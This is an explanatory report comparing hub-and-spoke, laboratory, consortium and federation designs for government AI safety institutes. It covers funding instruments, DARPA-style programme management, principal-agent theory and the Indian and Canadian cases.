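# Hub-and-spoke models for government AI safety research

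## What a hub-and-spoke research institute is

A government that wants evidence about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) has to get most of it from people it does not employ. Private companies build the most capable models and control much of the computing power needed to test them, and most of the researchers who understand these models work for those companies or for universities. Hiring them is difficult. In *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, Kore and Dhawan note that the leading companies pay substantially more than public institutes do, and they describe a significant gap between the pace of the technology and the public sector's understanding of it.

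One response to this problem is a hub-and-spoke research institute, which consists of a small central government body (the hub) and outside organisations (the spokes). The hub sets the research agenda, allocates work and money, and combines the results. The spokes, which may be universities, companies, non-profits or other public agencies, carry out the work that the hub allocates or funds. Much of this is directed research, in which the funder rather than the researcher sets the question, deliverables and timetable. India chose this design for its AI Safety Institute in January 2025. Other countries have built a government laboratory, convened a consortium or linked existing agencies in a federation.

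Money, tasks, data, access and results all pass between a hub and its spokes. The hub assigns tasks to the spokes and usually funds them through grants or contracts, although a spoke may have to add some of its own money. The spokes return results as test reports, software, datasets or draft guidelines, which the hub must check and combine. Data can move in either direction, since a university may hold field data that the hub lacks, and a hub inside government may see sensitive material from other agencies. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) suggests that institutes have benefited from such material, which organisations outside government could not have obtained. Access is probably the hardest to pass on. It covers computing power and, above all, frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A developer's permission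 for the hub to examine an unreleased model does not automatically extend to a university laboratory under contract to the hub.

### AI safety institutes since Bletchley Park

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests AI systems, researches their risks and advises government, usually without regulatory power. Araujo and colleagues divide the work into research, standards and cooperation, with safety evaluations central to all three. An evaluation tests how a system behaves and what it can do across a range of tasks, for example whether it could help someone mount a cyber-attack or make a biological weapon. Some evaluations are automated tests that a small team can run at scale. Others need outside specialists, such as red-teaming, where experts try to make a system produce harmful output, and studies of how much a model adds to what a person could already do.

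The model came from Britain, where the government announced a taskforce on foundation models in April 2023 with an initial £100 million and turned it into the AI Safety Institute later that year. The change coincided with the summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the participating governments signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. By October 2024, Araujo and colleagues had counted seven jurisdictions with an institute or something close to one. The European Union's AI Office differed from the others because it also enforces the EU's AI law. Governments launched an international network of institutes in Seoul in May 2024, and the network first met in San Francisco that November.

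Two of the founding institutes have since changed their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with a narrower focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation around mid-2025, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*.

Institutes' budgets have varied widely from the start. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the Centre for Future Generations, put British funding at £100 million, Canada's at 50 million Canadian dollars over five years and the American institute's at 10 million US dollars for 2024/25. Araujo and colleagues put the American staff at around a dozen. Whatever its formal design, a body of that size cannot cover cyber security, chemistry, biology and autonomous behaviour with its own people, so some reliance on outside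 work is almost unavoidable, and the designs differ in how they organise it.

### Four designs

In a government laboratory, public employees do the research. The leading example is the British institute, whose founders wanted it to work as a "startup within government", according to the Centre for Future Generations.

In a consortium, government convenes a group of organisations that mostly bring their own resources. The best-documented case is American. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards, invited members through a public notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023). Applicants wrote a letter of interest, and NIST said it would select from the complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. Members sign a cooperative research agreement, and NIST expects them to contribute expertise, models,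 data or products, support for infrastructure, and space for visiting researchers and meetings. NIST offered no grants in the notice. More than 280 organisations had taken part by NIST's count in May 2026, when the agency renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and broadened its brief to include innovation and adoption. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members may describe their participation only in set wording and must send outside pieces such as op-eds to the agency for clearance.

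A federation is an arrangement in which existing public bodies share a programme without merging into a new one. France set one up in early 2025, the national institute for AI evaluation and security (INESIA). It links the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science research institute Inria, the metrology and testing laboratory LNE and a state centre of expertise on digital regulation, without creating a new legal structure (Campus France, *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs*, 2025). This approach is attractive because a common complaint about AI safety institutes, summarised by Iyer in *From Safety to Innovation* (2024), is that they may duplicate bodies that already have the resources and capacity for the job.

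The table sets out each design in its pure form.

| Design | Who sets the questions | Who does the work | Who pays | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub and spoke | The hub, through open calls and allocated tasks | The spokes, with their own staff | The hub, often with a contribution from the spoke | The hub, the spoke or both, depending on the terms of the grant |
| Government laboratory | The laboratory's leadership, within a remit from ministers | Government employees | The national budget | The laboratory, within the limits of its agreements with developers |
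| Consortium | The convening agency, with members in task groups | Members' staff alongside agency staff | Mostly the members, in kind | The convening agency for joint outputs, the members for their own research |
| Federation | The member bodies jointly, under a coordinating office | The existing public bodies | The bodies' own budgets, with some shared programme money | Each body for its own work, or all of them under the shared name |

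Institutes mix these forms. The United States ran both a government institute and a consortium within the same agency. The British and American institutes do research in-house, but Araujo and colleagues found that institutes also work with outsiders through memoranda of understanding, open calls and grant programmes. Japan's institute announced that it would not conduct research and development and planned to draw on evaluations from its foreign counterparts. Even INESIA, the French federation, has something like a centre. According to LNE's own account (2025), two government offices lead the programme, one for defence and national security and one for enterprise.

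India's version also borrows from rival models. It is run by IndiaAI, the division of the electronics and IT ministry in charge of the national AI programme. IndiaAI's May 2025 call for partners admitted government agencies alongside companies and universities, which makes the design somewhat like a federation. Partners also had to cover at least half of project costs themselves, if the TICE News report *India Opens Call for Partners to Build Safe & Trusted AI Ecosystem* is right. A spoke that pays that much is closer to being a consortium member, and it may reasonably expect a say in which questions are researched.

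Asking who can change a project once it has started is therefore more useful than going by an institute's label. In a hub-and-spoke institute, the hub can change it. In a consortium, the convening agency has to persuade members who are spending their own money, and in a federation, the coordinating office has to negotiate with bodies that have other duties.

### Three meanings of the phrase

Officials use "hub and spoke" loosely. Indian government publications alone contain three senses of it, and each implies a different kind of institution.

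In one sense, a hub-and-spoke institute is a funding programme. The hub publishes themes, organisations propose projects, and the hub pays for those it selects. *India Takes the Lead* (IndiaAI, 2025), which announced India's institute, describes partners joining the hub and taking up projects under an existing part of the national AI programme. They apply through expressions of interest, which are open calls for organisations to propose projects or offer themselves as partners. The second call covered themes such as watermarking, stress-testing tools and deepfake detection. It drew more than 400 proposals, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office, and one resulting project concerns gender bias in agricultural AI. IndiaAI opened that call in December 2024, some weeks before the government announced the institute, so a ministry can evidently run this kind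 of programme without a research institute at its centre. Proposers choose their own question within a theme, so the initiative stays largely with them.

A delegated workforce gives the hub much more control. The May 2025 call asked each partner to set up a dedicated unit, called a cell, and IndiaAI described the cells as "decentralised capacity" of the institute. Partners offer staff and skills, and the institute decides what they work on, taking into account their expertise and the areas they proposed. IndiaAI expects these assignments to change as needs change. On paper, this is close to a laboratory whose employees work at other organisations.

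"Hub-and-spoke" can also describe just a communication network, in which the centre circulates information and arranges meetings but no one is obliged to produce research for anyone else. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, describes academia, startups, industry and government bodies as stakeholders who "connect through" a hub-and-spoke model. NIST used "hub" in a similar way in 2023, when it promised that its consortium would provide a hub for interested parties to work together. China's AI Safety Network, which does not use the hub-and-spoke label, illustrates a problem that can arise with any spoke. Araujo and colleagues (2024) could not establish whether the projects on its website had any input from the network or were work that the participating institutions would have done anyway.

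These senses call for different evidence of success. A long list of funded projects shows that a hub can attract proposals and fund them. It is weak evidence that the hub could get a particular model tested within a month, which is the purpose of a delegated workforce, and attendance at meetings is even weaker evidence of that.

### Where supporters of the designs disagree

Disputes between supporters of these designs mostly concern access to models, foreign partners, speed and accountability.

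Access matters most for pre-deployment testing, which examines a model before its developer releases it. An institute needs either the developer's agreement or a legal power to do this, and most have no such power. Britain began with promises of pre-release access, which Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, secured from the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Kore and Dhawan. Araujo and colleagues think that government status has probably helped institutes to negotiate, since a company that refuses may face stronger enforcement later. This favours a government laboratory, where a small number of public employees can handle a developer's secrets. A consortium offers another route, because the developers are members and can contribute models on their own terms. How much the need for access counts against a hub with many spokes depends on the research agenda, since work on deepfake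 detection or on bias in deployed systems can mostly use models that are already public.

Existing programmes differ on whether foreign organisations can take part. IndiaAI's eligible applicants were Indian institutions and entities under Indian law, whereas NIST encourages organisations outside the United States to apply to its consortium, subject to screening. A hub-and-spoke institute also has to choose whether a foreign institute should deal only with the hub or directly with the university that does the work. The Centre for Future Generations sees a tension between national interests and cooperation across the international network, and requiring all contact to go through the hub would bring that tension into each project.

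The evidence on speed is suggestive but indirect, because it compares new bodies with old ones rather than central work with dispersed work. The Centre for Future Generations found in 2024 that institutes built from scratch, particularly Britain's, appeared to be moving faster than those that grew out of existing bodies. Singapore was an exception, as it had repurposed an existing centre and already red-teamed a frontier model. A hub has to write calls for proposals, choose partners and sign agreements before research begins, but its spokes already have staff and equipment that a new laboratory would spend months acquiring.

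Accountability raises what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which the party that wants work done (the principal) relies on another party (the agent) that may know more and want something different. A university may want publications when the hub wants a quick answer, and a company in a consortium supplies evidence about its own products. A government laboratory has fewer agents to supervise, but it too depends on the companies it examines. Iyer notes the fear that close ties will lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains undue influence over its overseers, but adds that institutes can hardly avoid such ties because they need good relations with developers to obtain models. Some civil society groups have asked for formal seats in the institutes' governance and for open publication of evaluation methods where possible. A single laboratory could grant both requests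 on its own, while a hub would also have to write them into its agreements with every spoke.

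## How a central institute directs work done by others

A hub has no authority over a university's staff, so it directs their work through the questions it funds, the agreements it signs and the payments it releases. At each stage it has to take some things on trust. One example is the Alignment Project, a British fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably act as people intend. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) supports the fund alongside other governments, companies and philanthropic donors. The funders awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in the first round, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

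### The project cycle

The hub has most control at the beginning, when it chooses the questions. According to AISI's *Grants*, the institute sets out the research it wants to fund in problem books and research statements. A hub can also ask outsiders for questions. An earlier AISI programme aimed partly to crowdsource ideas about the challenges AI might pose to social systems and infrastructure, how to measure them and which responses to prioritise, according to the *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024). This makes sense for a hub that does not yet know a field well, but it leaves the programme's direction to whoever applies. Even a hub that writes its own questions needs outside researchers to tell it which ones they could answer with the time and models available.

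The hub then publishes a call for proposals, which sets the themes, the deadline and who may apply. The Alignment Project opened its call to universities, non-profits and companies on 30 July 2025 and closed it on 10 September. Its *Application Guidance* limited the first submission to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget.

An open call can't guarantee that the best team for a question will apply. A hub could instead approach that team directly, as managers at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's agency for high-risk research, once did. According to the Good Science Project, which writes about research funding, procurement reforms changed that practice by requiring agencies to publish a notice for purchases above $10,000 and wait thirty days before negotiating. An open call is slower than contacting a team directly,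 but it can reach people the hub has never heard of, which AISI gave as one reason for its systemic safety grants.

When the hub selects projects, it knows less about their prospects than the applicants do. A university, for example, knows whether the professor named in the proposal will have time for the work. The hub can check publications and budgets and ask for changes to a weak plan. In the Alignment Project, a research sponsor spent four weeks helping each shortlisted applicant with the full proposal, and a panel independent of the sponsors then assessed it. Projects are easy to change at this stage because neither side has hired anyone yet. The timetable allowed 14 to 16 weeks between the launch and the funding decision.

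The funding agreement turns the proposal into obligations. It can specify deliverables, milestones, reports and the hub's right to stop paying, but nobody can anticipate everything that might matter in a research project. If a developer releases a much more capable model halfway through, a spoke may be able to satisfy its agreement by finishing its tests on the old one.

Staged payment gives the hub some influence after it signs a funding agreement. The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears, once the recipient has submitted a report on its milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional circumstances. According to its *Cost Guidance*, it covers all eligible costs, so the amount paid depends on the recipient's spending rather than on a price for each output. A hub that pays this way can respond to problems within weeks, but it still has to rely on the spoke's account of who worked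 on the project and how far they got. The spoke must also cover the first month's salaries itself, which is easier for a large university than for a small non-profit.

Monitoring gives the institute some of the information that the reports leave out. While the applicant and sponsor are refining a proposal, the Alignment Project decides how often it will review the project, and it may add meetings with the sponsor. Recipients of AISI's Challenge Fund, which makes grants of up to £200,000, must report against financial and non-financial measures and attend regular progress meetings. These meetings are most useful when the person from the hub understands the work well enough to notice what is missing. But that person may find it hard to be strict about a project they helped to design.

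When a project ends, the Alignment Project's team reviews the final report to decide whether the recipient has met all the agreed outcomes. Checking whether the results are correct takes more work, such as running the spoke's code again, trying its method on new examples, or paying another group to repeat the experiment. A hub can do this quite cheaply for an automated test. It can seldom afford to repeat a large study with human participants, so it has to trust the spoke's raw data and the spoke's account of any experiments it left out.

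Publication and reuse are easy to neglect at the start. A university wants to publish, while a hub may want to withhold details that would help someone misuse a model, so the agreement has to settle who may publish and who can delay publication. Applicants to the Alignment Project had to explain how they would disseminate or apply their findings. For reuse, the hub needs the code and data, and the right to pass them to other spokes. An agreement cannot transfer the knowledge of the people who wrote the code as it can the code itself, and some of them will have changed jobs by the time the hub needs a correction.

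### Grants, cooperative agreements and contracts

The legal form of the agreement affects how much a hub can intervene once work has begun. Under Title 31 of the U.S. Code, a U.S. federal agency uses a procurement contract when it mainly wants to acquire property or services for the government's direct benefit or use. It uses a grant when it mainly wants to support a public purpose and does not expect "substantial involvement" in the activity, and a cooperative agreement when it has the same purpose but does expect substantial involvement. Congress introduced these distinctions in 1978.

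DARPA and some other agencies can also use an "other transaction", a type of agreement that is exempt from federal procurement regulations. No statute or regulation defines the term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). Congress gave DARPA this power in 1989. The usual reason for it is that some companies with advanced technology will not or cannot work under the ordinary rules.

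| Instrument | Main purpose | Agency's part in the work | Scope for direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | To support a public purpose | No substantial involvement expected | Mostly before the award, through the call and selection |
| Cooperative agreement | To support a public purpose | Substantial involvement expected | Throughout the project |
| Procurement contract | To acquire something for the government's own use | Depends on the contract | Strong over the specified product, weaker when the question changes |
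| Other transaction | Often research or prototypes | Depends on what the parties negotiate | As much as the parties agree |

The cooperative agreement in the table is different from the cooperative research agreement that members of NIST's consortium sign. Names and rules vary outside the United States, but the same distinctions are useful. The Alignment Project, for example, has sponsors and monthly reports that would make it similar to an American cooperative agreement.

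A procurement contract works well when the hub can describe the product it wants, such as a report on how a named model performs on an existing set of tests. If the hub wants a new way to detect deception by a model, it may not know what to order, and each change of plan could require an amendment. A contract therefore does not necessarily give the hub more control over research than a cooperative agreement does. *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms*, a 2026 paper, offers policymakers three questions for choosing a mechanism: can they describe the work, specify what would count as success, and identify the most capable people to do it? A hub that can answer yes to all three has a good case for a contract. One that would recognise a good deepfake detector but does not know who could build it might do better with a prize.

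Some evidence suggests that closer involvement improves results. *Public contracting for private innovation* (Bruce, de Figueiredo and Silverman, 2019) compared two kinds of US federal research agreements with companies: grants, and cooperative agreements, in which the agency is more involved. The study used 12 years of data, including records of where government scientists worked and what they knew. Cooperative agreements led to more patents, even after the researchers accounted for agencies choosing the form of each agreement. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, reported in its *Fact of the Week* (2018) that cooperative agreements were 28 per cent more likely than grants to produce a patent.

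Bruce and colleagues found that cooperative agreements improved early-stage, uncertain projects only when government scientists with relevant expertise were located near the company. A small hub that has contracted out all its technical work may therefore be unable to use the decision rights it has negotiated. The finding is not directly about safety research, since an institute wants reliable tests more than patents and many of its spokes are universities. But steering research probably requires at least as much expertise when the product is an evaluation.

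### DARPA's programme managers

DARPA is the best-known example of strongly directed outside research. It runs no laboratories. In 2021 it had just over 200 government employees, about 100 of them programme managers, and an annual budget of roughly $3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. In the 2020 financial year, 62 per cent of its research funding went to companies, 18 per cent to universities, and most of the rest to government laboratories and non-profits.

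DARPA's programme managers have authority at every stage of a programme. They define the challenges and milestones and lead the work, according to the agency's *Program Managers*. They can use outside reviewers to judge proposals but do not have to, whereas their counterparts at the National Science Foundation, a major American funder of basic science, select projects largely from the rankings of review panels. A DARPA manager can also end a project that is going badly and move the money elsewhere if the agency's leadership agrees. In *The DARPA Model*, a former manager describes offering teams technical help and setting milestones they had to meet for a programme to continue. Awards under a recent DARPA announcement include a schedule of milestones and payments, and a second phase that may depend on the outcome of the first.

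Managers often fund several teams in the same programme. Sometimes the teams build complementary parts of one technology. Other times they try different approaches to the same problem so that the agency can find out which works. The manager may periodically bring these teams together to compare findings.

Directing work this closely requires many expert staff. DARPA's *Our Research*, an archived page, reports about 100 managers for roughly 250 programmes, or 2.5 programmes each. At that ratio, a hub would need about five full-time managers to run a dozen programmes, plus staff to handle contracts and budgets. Five people would have been nearly half the staff of the American AI safety institute in 2024.

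DARPA appoints its managers for limited terms, generally three to five years, and about a quarter of them leave each year. The agency considers this turnover invigorating because people come to finish something rather than to build a career. The Congressional Research Service also reports concerns that turnover weakens institutional memory and leads to duplicated effort, and that managers who recruit their own successors draw on the same network. Losing institutional memory could be serious for a safety institute, because comparing this year's models with last year's requires someone who knows exactly how the earlier tests worked.

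DARPA has a strong reputation, but it is hard to establish whether its results justify copying its methods. The agency funded early work on the internet and stealth aircraft, but also a "mechanical elephant" for the jungles of Vietnam, which its director cancelled. Fuchs (2019), who studies the agency's model, notes that large-scale causal evaluation has been difficult and that one success can justify many failures in long-term, high-risk research. The second point is hard to apply to safety testing, because an institute that examines ten dangerous capabilities and misses nine cannot offset the failures with one excellent result. DARPA's approach seems better suited to a hub's search for new methods, such as techniques for controlling AI systems, than to routine testing.

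### Paying for what can be measured

The principal-agent problem is central to every arrangement described so far. Before signing, a spoke knows more than the hub about its own ability, and afterwards the hub cannot see most of what the spoke does. Economists' standard remedy is to link pay to results. But results depend partly on luck, so a cautious agent will demand extra money for carrying the risk, and the principal has to balance stronger motivation against that cost.

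*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows that the problem gets worse when an agent has more than one task. In its example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may work harder, but they may also neglect whatever the test does not cover, such as curiosity and creative thinking. A reward therefore affects how agents divide their attention as well as how hard they work. If the principal can measure only one of two tasks, it may do best to offer a weak reward for that task or none at all.

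In their model, the principal pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit of measured output. When one task is measurable and the other is not, the best rate for the bonus is

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much harder extra effort on one task makes effort on the other, while C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task gets harder as the agent does more of it. The agent's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the amount of luck or error in the measure. More risk aversion or a noisier measure makes the denominator larger and the bonus smaller, which is the older result. The new result is that competition between the tasks (a positive C₁₂) also reduces the bonus, through the numerator.

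Suppose both tasks are worth 1 and the agent does not mind risk, so r is 0. If the tasks do not compete, C₁₂ is 0 and the best bonus is 1, the full value of the output. If they compete strongly, with C₁₂/C₂₂ at 0.8, the best bonus falls to 0.2. Measuring the first task better would not raise it, because a larger bonus would still draw effort away from the second task, which nobody can measure. If the tasks helped each other, C₁₂ would be negative and the bonus should be larger than 1.

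Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved a stronger result for jobs that are worth nothing without the unmeasured task. The principal should then pay a fixed fee with no bonus, even if the agent is indifferent to risk. They assume that the agent will willingly do a certain amount of work and divide it as the principal asks. This fits many academics, who chose their subject because they like it, but is less obviously true of a contractor with several other clients.

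If a hub pays a spoke for each benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI models), the spoke would earn more from four thin benchmarks than from one careful one. The hub can easily count benchmarks, but it cannot easily tell whether the tasks resemble the danger they stand for, whether the spoke has checked the answers, or whether the questions have leaked into developers' training data. Attending to these problems takes time that the spoke could spend on another benchmark. Four benchmarks would also look better than one in the hub's annual report. Payment per tool has the same effect, since a detector that works on the demonstration examples earns the full price even if it fails on everything else.

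The theory suggests that the hub can pay the spoke's costs, as the Alignment Project does, which removes the direct reward for volume. Some pressure to produce would remain, because a spoke that wants another grant still needs to show output from the last one. The hub can also inspect quality closely enough to reward it. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that manufacturers who pay workers by the piece often monitor quality carefully.

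A hub could also give different kinds of work to different spokes. In the model, the principal does best to put easily measured tasks in one job, with strong rewards, and hard-to-measure tasks in another. For example, a hub could pay a testing company for each completed run of an established test, with penalties for lateness, and pay a university a fixed sum to research whether the test measures anything useful. A spoke that did both would be tempted to neglect the research.

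Restrictions on other activities can replace bonuses. In the model, a principal that cannot measure performance well should limit the agent's outside work more strictly, because this makes the principal's task relatively more attractive. India's requirement that partners create a dedicated unit can work this way if the unit's staff do not also have a full teaching load.

An agent that owns a long-lived asset has a reason to look after it, so the principal can reward output more strongly without leading the agent to neglect the asset. If the hub owns a benchmark and pays for new ones, the spoke has little reason to maintain the existing one. A spoke that owns the benchmark and builds its reputation on it has more reason to correct mistakes, although it may also be reluctant to admit them.

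Holmstrom and Milgrom support their theory with evidence from business. Electronics companies, for example, tended to employ their own sales staff rather than independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure. This finding is awkward for supporters of hub-and-spoke institutes, because much of the value of safety research is also hard to measure, which suggests that a government should employ the people who do it. Supporters can reply that many of the best researchers would not accept the job, but a hub then has to pay for supervision that a laboratory with its own staff could partly avoid.

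### One hub and twelve spokes

Routing all contact through the hub reduces the number of links to maintain, and the reduction grows as spokes are added. Suppose a hub divides a report on a new model into 12 parts and gives one to each of 12 spokes. There are 12 links if all contact runs through the hub, compared with 78 (13 × 12 / 2) if all 13 bodies deal with one another. Another spoke would add one link in the first case and 13 in the second.

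Communicating through the hub saves the spokes effort but concentrates the work in the hub. Twelve spokes reporting monthly produce 144 reports a year. If each takes a day to read and answer, they take about two-thirds of one person's working year. Spokes that never talk to one another may also discover too late that they have used incompatible data or tested different versions of the model. Occasional meetings like those DARPA managers hold would prevent some of this without all 78 links.

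Timing is a bigger problem. If each of the 12 spokes has a 90 per cent chance of delivering on time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is 0.9^12, or about 28 per cent, so the full report will probably be late. For a 90 per cent chance of a punctual report, each spoke would have to be on time more than 99 per cent of the time.

The hub can improve the odds by changing the assignments or the report, at a price.

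| Arrangement | Probability of being on time | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 parts needed, one spoke for each | 0.28 | The starting point |
| Any 10 of the 12 parts are enough | 0.89 | Up to two gaps in the report |
| All 12 parts needed, two spokes for each | 0.89 | Twice the research budget and 24 links for the hub |
| Only six parts, two of the 12 spokes for each | 0.94 | Half the coverage |
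| Spokes' deadlines a month early, with nine in ten late spokes finishing within that month | 0.89 | Older results at publication |
| Four quarterly reports, with three parts in each | 0.73 for each report | A year's wait for the full picture |

If the work is staggered over four quarters, one late spoke holds up three parts instead of 12, and readers get something useful in the first quarter. Staggering does not make the spokes more punctual, so the probability that all four reports appear on time is still 0.28. Since models change quickly, the first report may also be out of date before the last one appears, and its results may not be comparable with later ones.

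Overlapping assignments also let the hub check results, which may be a better reason to fund them. If two spokes test the same thing separately and disagree, the hub learns that at least one result needs attention. This only works if the hub keeps the two spokes' work separate. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that a principal should never make two agents jointly responsible for the same task, but their model covers agents who pool their effort and produce a single measured result, so it leaves out what the hub can learn by comparing two independent results.

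These figures assume that delays are independent, which is unlikely. If a developer gives access to its model three weeks late, all 12 spokes will be late, and so would a second set of 12. In the extreme case where all delays share one cause, the full report is on time with probability 0.9 and duplication does not help. The hub can itself be a shared cause of delay, because every spoke waits for its instructions, comments and payments.

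A hub with limited money could duplicate only the essential parts. If three of the 12 parts are essential and each goes to two spokes, the probability that all three arrive on time is about 0.97, again assuming independent delays. This takes 15 assignments instead of 24, and the other nine parts can follow when they are ready.

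## The case for spreading research across existing institutions

Supporters of distributed research argue that the people who can do the work already have jobs elsewhere, though they rarely deny that a dozen spokes are harder to manage than a single laboratory. Canada, which launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, has acted on this view more openly than most. In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), Stephen Toope promised a research programme that would "draw on the strengths of Canada's robust AI scientific community". Toope was president of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit that already ran a national research programme, the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy. In BetaKit's *CIFAR leader expects CAISI to help inform AI policy in Canada*, Carole Piovesan, a lawyer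 specialising in AI, praised the institute for "leveraging a lot of what we already have in place".

One attraction of funding researchers at their existing institutions is the lower cost. A professor who joins a government laboratory leaves behind students, colleagues and often equipment, whereas a grant lets the government draw on all of them while the university keeps paying the professor. Canada's first round of grants cost C$1 million and could support up to 20 postdoctoral researchers across ten projects, according to *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025).

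Supporters' further claim that a new laboratory takes years to staff is less certain. Britain's institute recruited people with more than 50 years' combined experience at leading AI companies within 81 days of its founding, according to the Centre for Future Generations, which credits much of that speed to the prime minister's support. The EU's AI Office still had no chief scientist or head of its safety unit after more than 104 days. Existing institutions have to recruit too. *Amii Trust & Safety* (Lefaivre Škopac, 2026) describes how Amii, a national AI institute in Edmonton, spent part of 2025 building a five-person safety team. A government without Britain's money and political backing would probably do better to borrow researchers than to hire them, but some spokes may not have a safety team to borrow from.

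Some harms are easier to study for institutions close to the people affected. A tester who does not read Telugu cannot tell whether a model's answer in that language is dangerous. Canada's institute contributed work in Telugu, Cantonese and Farsi to joint tests led by Singapore and Britain, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister. A central laboratory could hire a Telugu speaker, so the argument for spreading research is stronger where researchers also need a community's trust. In one Canadian project, a university, a member of the Secwepemc Nation and a technology company are testing a way for Indigenous communities to oversee AI themselves. A government laboratory would struggle to do that alone.

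The last argument is that several centres are less likely than one to miss a hazard. Suppose a single centre has a 30 per cent chance of missing a particular hazard. If three centres look for it independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.3³, or just under 3 per cent. But researchers who trained in the same field tend to overlook the same things. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the whole field overlooks the hazard, and that otherwise each centre independently has a 12.5 per cent chance of missing it. A single centre still misses it 30 per cent of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125), but all three now miss it about 20 per cent of the time, and adding a fourth or fifth centre of the same kind would barely lower that figure.

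Canada's first round probably resembled the second case. All ten projects included at least one Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a post for leading researchers under the strategy CIFAR runs, and all ten had a member at one of the three national AI institutes (Amii, Mila in Montréal and the Vector Institute in Toronto). The second round drew on a wider group. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) lists eight projects by sociologists, economists and specialists in Indigenous governance as well as computer scientists, and names a chair in only two of them. To guard against blind spots, a hub has to choose spokes that differ from one another, which takes more effort than funding the best-known groups.

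### Two proposals for India

Two articles made the case for a distributed institute in India shortly before the government chose that model. Rudra Chaudhuri, then director of the think tank Carnegie India, wrote the first, *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (Chaudhuri, 2024), in September 2024. He imagined "both a physical location and a series of connections" to existing communities of innovators, and suggested basing the institute at a leading technology university or an incubator for social-impact projects. The institute would offer laboratories and cheap computing power to people working on agriculture, water or health, including technologists from abroad, who could adapt open-source language models using data from India and similar countries.

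Chaudhuri was partly answering sceptics in industry and government who feared that an institute would become another regulator. Under his plan, ministries would still make the rules. His essay, which he offered as "loose thoughts", leaves open who would choose the research questions. That matters because an institute based at a university could easily end up studying whatever the university already does well.

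A month later, *India's AI Safety Institute* (Sahiba, 2024), an article in Tech Policy Press, explicitly called for a hub-and-spoke model. Jameela Sahiba works on AI at The Dialogue, a technology think tank in New Delhi. She wanted the hub to set the agenda and the spokes to include startups, large companies, universities, civil society organisations and government bodies. The institute would focus on how sectors such as healthcare, finance and logistics use AI, and would look for harms specific to India's languages and cultures.

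Startups and civil society organisations could supply information that universities often lack. A startup that sells a chatbot to clinics sees how the chatbot fails with real patients, and a charity that helps fraud victims may hear about a new scam months before anyone publishes a paper on it. But a hub that pays in arrears could exclude some charities, and it would have to check a startup's evidence about its own product. Sahiba also wanted the institute to be well funded and to employ leading researchers who track new harms, so the government would still have to pay for expert staff under her plan.

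### Canada's two streams

At Canada's institute, an office in the innovation ministry leads policy and international work, and the research runs in two streams. CIFAR manages one, in which researchers propose their own projects. In the other, the National Research Council, the federal research organisation, carries out projects that the government directs.

CIFAR's share is C$27 million, a little over half of the institute's initial C$50 million. The agreement runs from November 2024 to March 2029, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Grants and Contributions* lists the results the ministry expects from it. One is to give policymakers knowledge about AI safety. The others concern skills and infrastructure, cooperation between institutions, keeping qualified people and passing on knowledge. On paper, then, CIFAR's main job is to build a research community, and answering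 the government's questions is secondary.

The National Research Council's stream is closer to directed research. According to the ministry's briefing, it has 13 projects, on subjects such as deepfake detection, safe robotic automation and the risks of autonomous AI agents. In *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch*, written soon after the launch, da Mota (2024) expected this stream to include classified work, which would be hard to place with a university. The Canadian government has thus kept the work it most wants to control in-house, so Canada's experience is better evidence about funding universities than about directing their research.

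By the end of March 2026, CIFAR had announced 24 projects in four groups.

| Award | Announced | Projects | Size | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst Grants, first round | June 2025 | 10 | C$100,000 each | One year |
| Solution Networks | November 2025 | 2 | C$700,000 each | Two years |
| Alignment projects with Britain | February 2026 | 4 | C$165,000 each | One year, with a possible second |
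| Catalyst Projects, second round | March 2026 | 8 | Over C$1 million in total | Not announced |

The Catalyst awards fund speculative ideas. In the first round, Alán Aspuru-Guzik of the University of Toronto received a grant to design safeguards for chemistry laboratories run by AI systems. His team planned a recorder like an aircraft's black box, a set of AI agents to supervise the work, and a digital copy of the laboratory to monitor conditions. Gauthier Gidel at Mila proposed an automated way to find prompts that get past a language model's safeguards, so that developers can test their models more cheaply.

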